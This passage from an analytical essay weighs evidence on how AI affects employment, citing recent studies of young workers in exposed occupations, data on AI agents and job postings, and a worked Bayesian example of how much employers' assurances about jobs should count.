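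Nearly all the predictions are American, and other countries have different unions, laws and ways of paying for services. Many of the predictions are also too vague to score without reading them generously. A stricter judge could exclude the statement from the translators' federation, and a more lenient one could count Amazon's as a clear success.

Systematic research avoids some of these problems. Hötte and colleagues used fixed rules to find studies instead of choosing memorable ones. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how exposed American workers were to new technology over almost two centuries and compared this with census counts of their occupations. It found that technology in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for better-paid occupations and those requiring more education. But these studies record only what happened to workers,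 so they can't show whether it matched what workers had been told to expect.

To test this fairly, researchers could draw a random sample of occupations and technologies, including forgotten ones, and search newspapers, company records and parliamentary debates for every prediction made before the outcome was known. People who did not know the outcome would then record what each speaker had predicted and over what period. Others would check employment, pay and what happened to the workers already in those jobs after 10, 25 and 45 years, in several countries, and compare the results with those in similar occupations that did not adopt the technology. Occupations that disappeared from the statistics would have to stay in the sample.

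The researchers would also need to include new firms and follow them for long enough. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found that American firms operating before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs over the next twenty years, while firms that started later added 43.1 million. Much of this was ordinary turnover unrelated to computers. But in the industries most exposed to automation, older firms had clearly fallen behind by 1982, while any gain at newer firms came later and is too imprecise to be sure of. A study that followed only the original employers, or stopped after four years, could mistake jobs moving between firms for a permanent loss.

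Such a dataset would have to be large. If 66 percent of occupations grow anyway and 73 percent of those predicted to grow do so, as with the Bureau's projections for 1984–95, researchers would need about 350 independent claims to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need many more to compare employers with professional bodies or to find out which kinds of assurance are reliable.

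## How much should such claims count when the technology is advanced AI?

Nobody has built a dataset of that kind, so anyone judging a claim about AI and jobs must rely on the uneven record of older machines and a few years of early data on AI. In the United States, those data show little overall job loss but a growing shortage of jobs for young people in the occupations where AI can do the most.

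### Promises and warnings since 2025

Governments have mostly been reassuring. The White House plan of July 2025 promised that AI would complement Americans' work. It also promised that building AI infrastructure would create high-paying jobs, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The administration gave workers no protections they could enforce if these promises failed. The plan offered plenty of retraining but did not mention pay, discrimination or other legal problems that AI can cause at work, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025).

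In August 2026 the British MP Afzal Khan asked what the government was doing about workers whom AI might displace. Andrew Western replied for the Department for Work and Pensions that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation", according to UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026). He mentioned free training, which the government hopes will reach 10 million workers by 2030, and a new institute to study AI's economic effects. Anyone can check whether the training meets its target, but Western gave no forecast of employment.

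Chakraborty reported that the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo wanted AI to support humans. But in August 2026 the country's trade and industry minister, Tan See Leng, warned that AI would bring economic growth but might not create jobs as growth had before (Liang 2026, *AI will drive Singapore's economic growth, but may not fuel job creation*). Ministers seldom volunteer such news, so Tan's warning is probably more informative than another assurance would have been.

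At least one professional body, the American Translators Association, has become more guarded too.

People who build, sell or invest in AI disagree openly about its effect on jobs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes several of them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" and argues that it increases demand for labour. The investor Marc Andreessen said that until December 2025, AI had not been good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. That defends AI against blame for earlier cuts but gives little indication of its future effect. Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock worried that the graduates of 2026 could face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years".

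In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). A year later he was saying that people would do the last 10 percent of each job. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected more people to have lost their jobs to AI already, according to Fairlie and Wu, so at least one insider overestimated the speed of change, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiology.

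### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

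Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, although people often quote the 19 percent as the share of jobs lost.

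By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The 13 and 16 percent figures in earlier versions of the study aren't comparable because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent in the whole sample, which is hard to reconcile with claims of mass replacement.

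Firms produced the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. A firm could therefore honestly assure its existing staff that AI will not replace them, but students could not tell from that whether they would be hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its AI system, Claude, to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. The employment losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly did the tasks, while employment was flat or rising where it mostly helped, especially for experienced workers. Institutions that say AI will help workers may therefore be right about some occupations and wrong about others. The current pattern of use may not last, though, because people might hand over whole tasks once they no longer need to correct the results.

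The type of knowledge an occupation depends on may explain why age matters. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on practice. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, separate two effects of adopting AI: the firm becomes more productive, and each type of worker's tasks change. A firm could easily end up wanting more senior lawyers and fewer junior ones.

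The three economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, that some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The education result is hard to interpret because exposed jobs tend to need more schooling, so adjusting for education might remove either a misleading comparison or part of AI's real effect.

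The main rival explanations also have problems. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Exposed young workers had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the end of a hiring boom doesn't fully explain their later losses. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody yet knows how large a part.

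A policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so if the decline began earlier, something else must have started it.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures how exposed university subjects are to AI, based on the occupations their graduates usually enter, and tracks how graduates' employment and earnings changed after late 2022. It reports that for the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

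### Little change in the totals

If young graduates were struggling badly, one might expect more of them to be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu looked for such a rise in the government's monthly household survey through August 2026. They focused on June, July and August, when graduates' unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year, and compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

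They found no spike in graduate unemployment and no statistically significant relative rise. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but haven't started looking. Counting them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still showed no significant increase. Fink's fear about the class of 2026 had not come true by August.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop isn't counted as unemployed, though the loss may show up in lower earnings. Young women found other work when dial telephones replaced operators, and many graduates may be doing the same at lower pay. The survey may also be too small to detect a modest rise in unemployment.

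Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish government records to estimate AI's effect on earnings and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after adoption, according to Esposito and Zhang. This is strong evidence about the first workplace chatbots in one country, but weaker evidence about AI agents.

### Agents and jobs that nobody advertised

AI can now do at least part of the work in software development, data analysis, customer service, translation and document review, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes in *AI and the Economy*. In a 2025 test of economically valuable tasks, AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time, and current systems are considerably better. Agents have also become a large part of AI use, accounting for 1.1 quadrillion of about two quadrillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in the data that Tsyvinski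 (2026) analysed in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*.

Those data came from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models. Tsyvinski measured each listed American company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with their weekly use, then compared exposure with 34.8 million job postings. A company one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months, and 3.20 percent lower over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which made agents much more capable, the six-month difference was 4.73 percent.

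The drop in postings was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Overall AI use had no clear association with postings once Tsyvinski accounted for agents, which suggests that studies of earlier chatbots may be a poor guide to what comes next. But share prices are an indirect measure, and they could pick out companies in industries that were cutting back for other reasons while the use of agents was rising. Postings also miss people hired through referrals and internal moves.

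*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a broader comparison by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if they had kept growing at the 2005 to 2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the rest of the 1.5 million gap is growth that never happened. Other kinds of work added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

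The 1.5 million figure is only as reliable as the trend line behind it. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and the researchers accept that both may have contributed. The entry-level share of job postings fits the AI explanation a little better. In the year to June 2026, that share was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had barely changed in the economy as a whole.

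### Why losses might come before new jobs

Even if AI is already reducing hiring, the loss might be temporary. Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses appear before job creation because existing businesses have the customers and products they need to use AI at once. A new business has to develop a product, find customers and grow before it hires many people, and its founders may do the early work themselves.

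In their economic model, if AI suddenly became 50 percent more efficient, paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent at once and recover after about three years. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, hours would fall by at most 0.23 percent, recover just before the end of the seventh year, and be about 0.3 percent above their original path after 15 years.

They then looked for these effects in government data on American workplaces up to early 2026. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT's release had since lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, but the losses were no faster than before the release, and new workplaces added more jobs than the older ones lost. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the loss was 14.7 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

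A slow version of Esposito and Zhang's model would produce almost exactly these results, but so would AI having no effect on employment, as they acknowledge. The evidence on new businesses is a little more encouraging. Studies they cite find 10 to 20 percent more business formation in the industries where AI helps most with starting a company, although many of those businesses may never employ anyone.

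The forecast of recovery also depends on the model's assumptions that AI improves once, by 50 percent, and that every new product needs some paid human work to maintain it. People who expect AI to replace most workers would reject both. Even under these assumptions, paid hours can still be about half a percent lower after 15 years if households take more of their extra income as leisure. Both economists work at the AI company micro1, so they may have an interest in the optimistic reading, though they acknowledge how little the data can prove.

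The argument needs a deadline, because without one people can use it to excuse any amount of early job loss by saying that new jobs are on their way. If the seven years start with ChatGPT's release, large losses that have not begun to reverse by 2030 should count heavily against the argument.

### Reasons to trust the historical record

The best reason to expect AI to resemble older machines is that employers change slowly. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI only when that lowers the total cost, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the result. A system that writes a contract in a minute may save little if a lawyer needs two hours to check it.

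Adoption figures partly support this. About 45 percent of employed American adults were using generative AI for work by the second quarter of 2026, but only 24 percent of businesses with employees were using AI in October. Generative AI has spread among workers about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the personal computer, measured from the first usable product.

Comparative advantage is another reason to hope that people will keep some work even if AI is better at all of it. Suppose an hour of computing lets AI write 100 reports or interview 10 clients, while a person can write one report or interview one client in an hour. AI is better at both tasks, but each interview it conducts uses computing that could have produced 10 reports. If computing is scarce, a firm does better by leaving the interviews to people.

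Comparative advantage protects work better than it protects pay. Suppose an hour of a person's interviewing saves a tenth of an hour of computing. If computing costs $500 an hour, an employer could pay the person up to $50 an hour, but if the price drops to $50, the employer could pay at most $5. The person would still have a comparative advantage in interviewing, but couldn't live on that wage.

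The third reason for optimism is that new kinds of work appear. Roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, and among professionals the share was 74 percent, according to research that Esposito and Zhang cite. Some of those titles are new names for old work, and the change took 78 years. Still, someone in 1940 who assessed which existing jobs machines could do would have missed more than half of the jobs Americans held in 2018.

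Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reaches the familiar conclusion that AI will take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves. The "perhaps" matters because the jobs' survival depends on people keeping enough of the tasks.

### Reasons to doubt it

Older machines usually did one kind of work. A dial telephone could connect a call but couldn't type a letter, so young women who might have become operators could become typists. An AI system that answers customers' calls can also write letters, translate them and keep the accounts. Workers who leave one occupation may find the same technology in the next one they try.

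By one estimate from before AI agents became common, language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of 19 percent. Zeytoon-Nejad points out that earlier automation mostly took over routine physical work and left the thinking to people, whereas AI also takes over some of the thinking. He still expects many workers to compete mainly with other workers who use AI better, which was also Langlotz's view of radiology.

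AI can also improve and spread faster than earlier technologies. Bell took about sixty years to convert its telephones to dial because engineers had to install equipment in one exchange after another. A company that has trained an AI model can copy it almost instantly and run it in many places at once. Customers still have to reorganise their work around the first model they adopt, but switching to a better one may then require very little further change. Someone who retrains for three years could find that AI can already do the new job by the time they finish.

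The most serious objection is that AI may also do the new tasks. Rising demand would then do as little to create jobs as it did for telephone operators once customers dialled their own local calls. Unlike a telephone switch, AI could have this effect in many occupations at once.

The historical record seems more useful for judging how quickly employers will change than where displaced workers will go. The reassuring cases depended on workers having other jobs to move into or on the machine being unable to do part of the old job, and AI could make both less likely.

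### What would change each side's mind

There will be less reason to trust the historical record if the employment gap among young workers spreads to experienced ones. By August 2026 there was already a hint of this in data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company cited by Esposito and Zhang. Using online profiles, the company estimated that the gap in the most exposed occupations was 20 percent for the youngest workers and 7 percent for workers of all ages. The payroll study found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and it is too early to tell whether the difference between the two results comes from the data or from the labour market.

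High unemployment that persists when spending is strong would be much more serious. In the 1960s, employers hired the jobless once demand recovered, which showed that machines had not made them unemployable. If demand grew strongly and companies met it by buying more computing instead of hiring, that would show the opposite. New firms that grew large with hardly any employees would be further evidence.

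People who think AI will affect workers differently from earlier automation should change their minds if most employers come to use capable agents for ordinary work and still keep hiring people in exposed occupations, including beginners, at wages that keep up with other jobs. Continued hiring while adoption is low can't provide this evidence, because a technology that few employers use has had little chance to replace anyone. Employment totals aren't enough on their own either, because pay can fall behind while the number of jobs holds up, as happened with translators.

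Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs can be checked in May 2030. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11 percent in the 43 months to June 2026. At that pace, it would be about 22 percent below its 2022 level by May 2030, well short of the half he warned of. The comparison is rough because not all entry-level white-collar workers are young or in exposed occupations, and better agents could speed up the decline. But if the fall is still around a fifth in 2030, Amodei will have overstated the loss, even if he correctly identified who would be affected.

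### How much one assurance should change an estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an occupation will shrink sharply, and then hears an employer say that AI will only assist its workers. If employers make this claim in 90 percent of cases where jobs last and 80 percent of cases where they don't, the chance that the occupation will shrink becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

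The assurance has lowered the estimate by just three percentage points.

Now suppose the employer makes a commitment that would be expensive to break, and that employers do this in 60 percent of cases where jobs last and 20 percent where they don't. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often employers give assurances before jobs disappear. The nearest real figures are for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' favourable projections for 1984–95. Using them would lower a 50 percent chance of shrinking to 42 percent.

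An employer's silence can be more informative than its reassurance. If employers reassure workers in 90 percent of cases where automation helps them and 80 percent where it replaces them, they stay silent in 10 and 20 percent. Silence should then raise the estimated chance of replacement from 50 to 67 percent. Tan's admission about jobs in Singapore therefore deserves more attention than a minister's optimism.

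Assurances from several companies count for less when the companies read the same consultants' reports and want to calm the same workers, because such assurances are hardly independent. Nine independent assurances would together lower the estimate to about 26 percent, almost as far as one costly commitment would.

The starting estimate usually matters more than the assurance. Between 1999 and 2018, about one American occupation in eight lost more than 45 percent of its jobs. Someone who thinks AI will be no more disruptive than the technologies of that period might start with a 12.5 percent chance of such a loss, and an employer's ordinary assurance would lower this to 11 percent. Someone who thinks AI is very different might start at 50 percent and end at 47. They would still be more than thirty percentage points apart because they disagree about whether history applies to AI, and the assurance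 does almost nothing to resolve that disagreement.

A costly commitment is also evidence only about what it covers. The New York printers had a job guarantee even though typesetting had no future.

### Questions for the next claim

Anyone who hears a new claim about AI and jobs can ask which outcome the speaker means, by when, how large the change will be, and what the speaker would lose by being wrong. Recent statements vary in how well they answer these questions.

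| Statement | Outcome | Date | Number | Cost to the speaker if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2025: AI will complement work, not replace it | Unclear | None | None | Some political embarrassment |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate entry-level white-collar jobs | Number of jobs | By May 2030 | About half | Mostly reputation |
| Huang, 2026: AI does not reduce jobs | Demand for labour | None | None | Very little |
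| Tan, August 2026: AI may not create jobs as growth did before | Job creation | None | None | Very little |
| Western, September 2026: the government aims to train workers in AI | Training, not jobs | By 2030 | 10 million | A missed public target |

Companies could easily write a better assurance by committing to a number of jobs and a payment if they fall short. Suppose an insurer tells its 1,000 claims handlers that AI will support them. It could instead promise to employ at least 900 claims handlers at the end of 2030, counting contractors separately, and to pay $60,000 into a retraining fund for every position below that number. If only 700 positions remained, the insurer would owe $12 million. Workers could compare that sum with what the company would save by cutting the jobs. If the savings were much larger, they would know not to rely on the promise.
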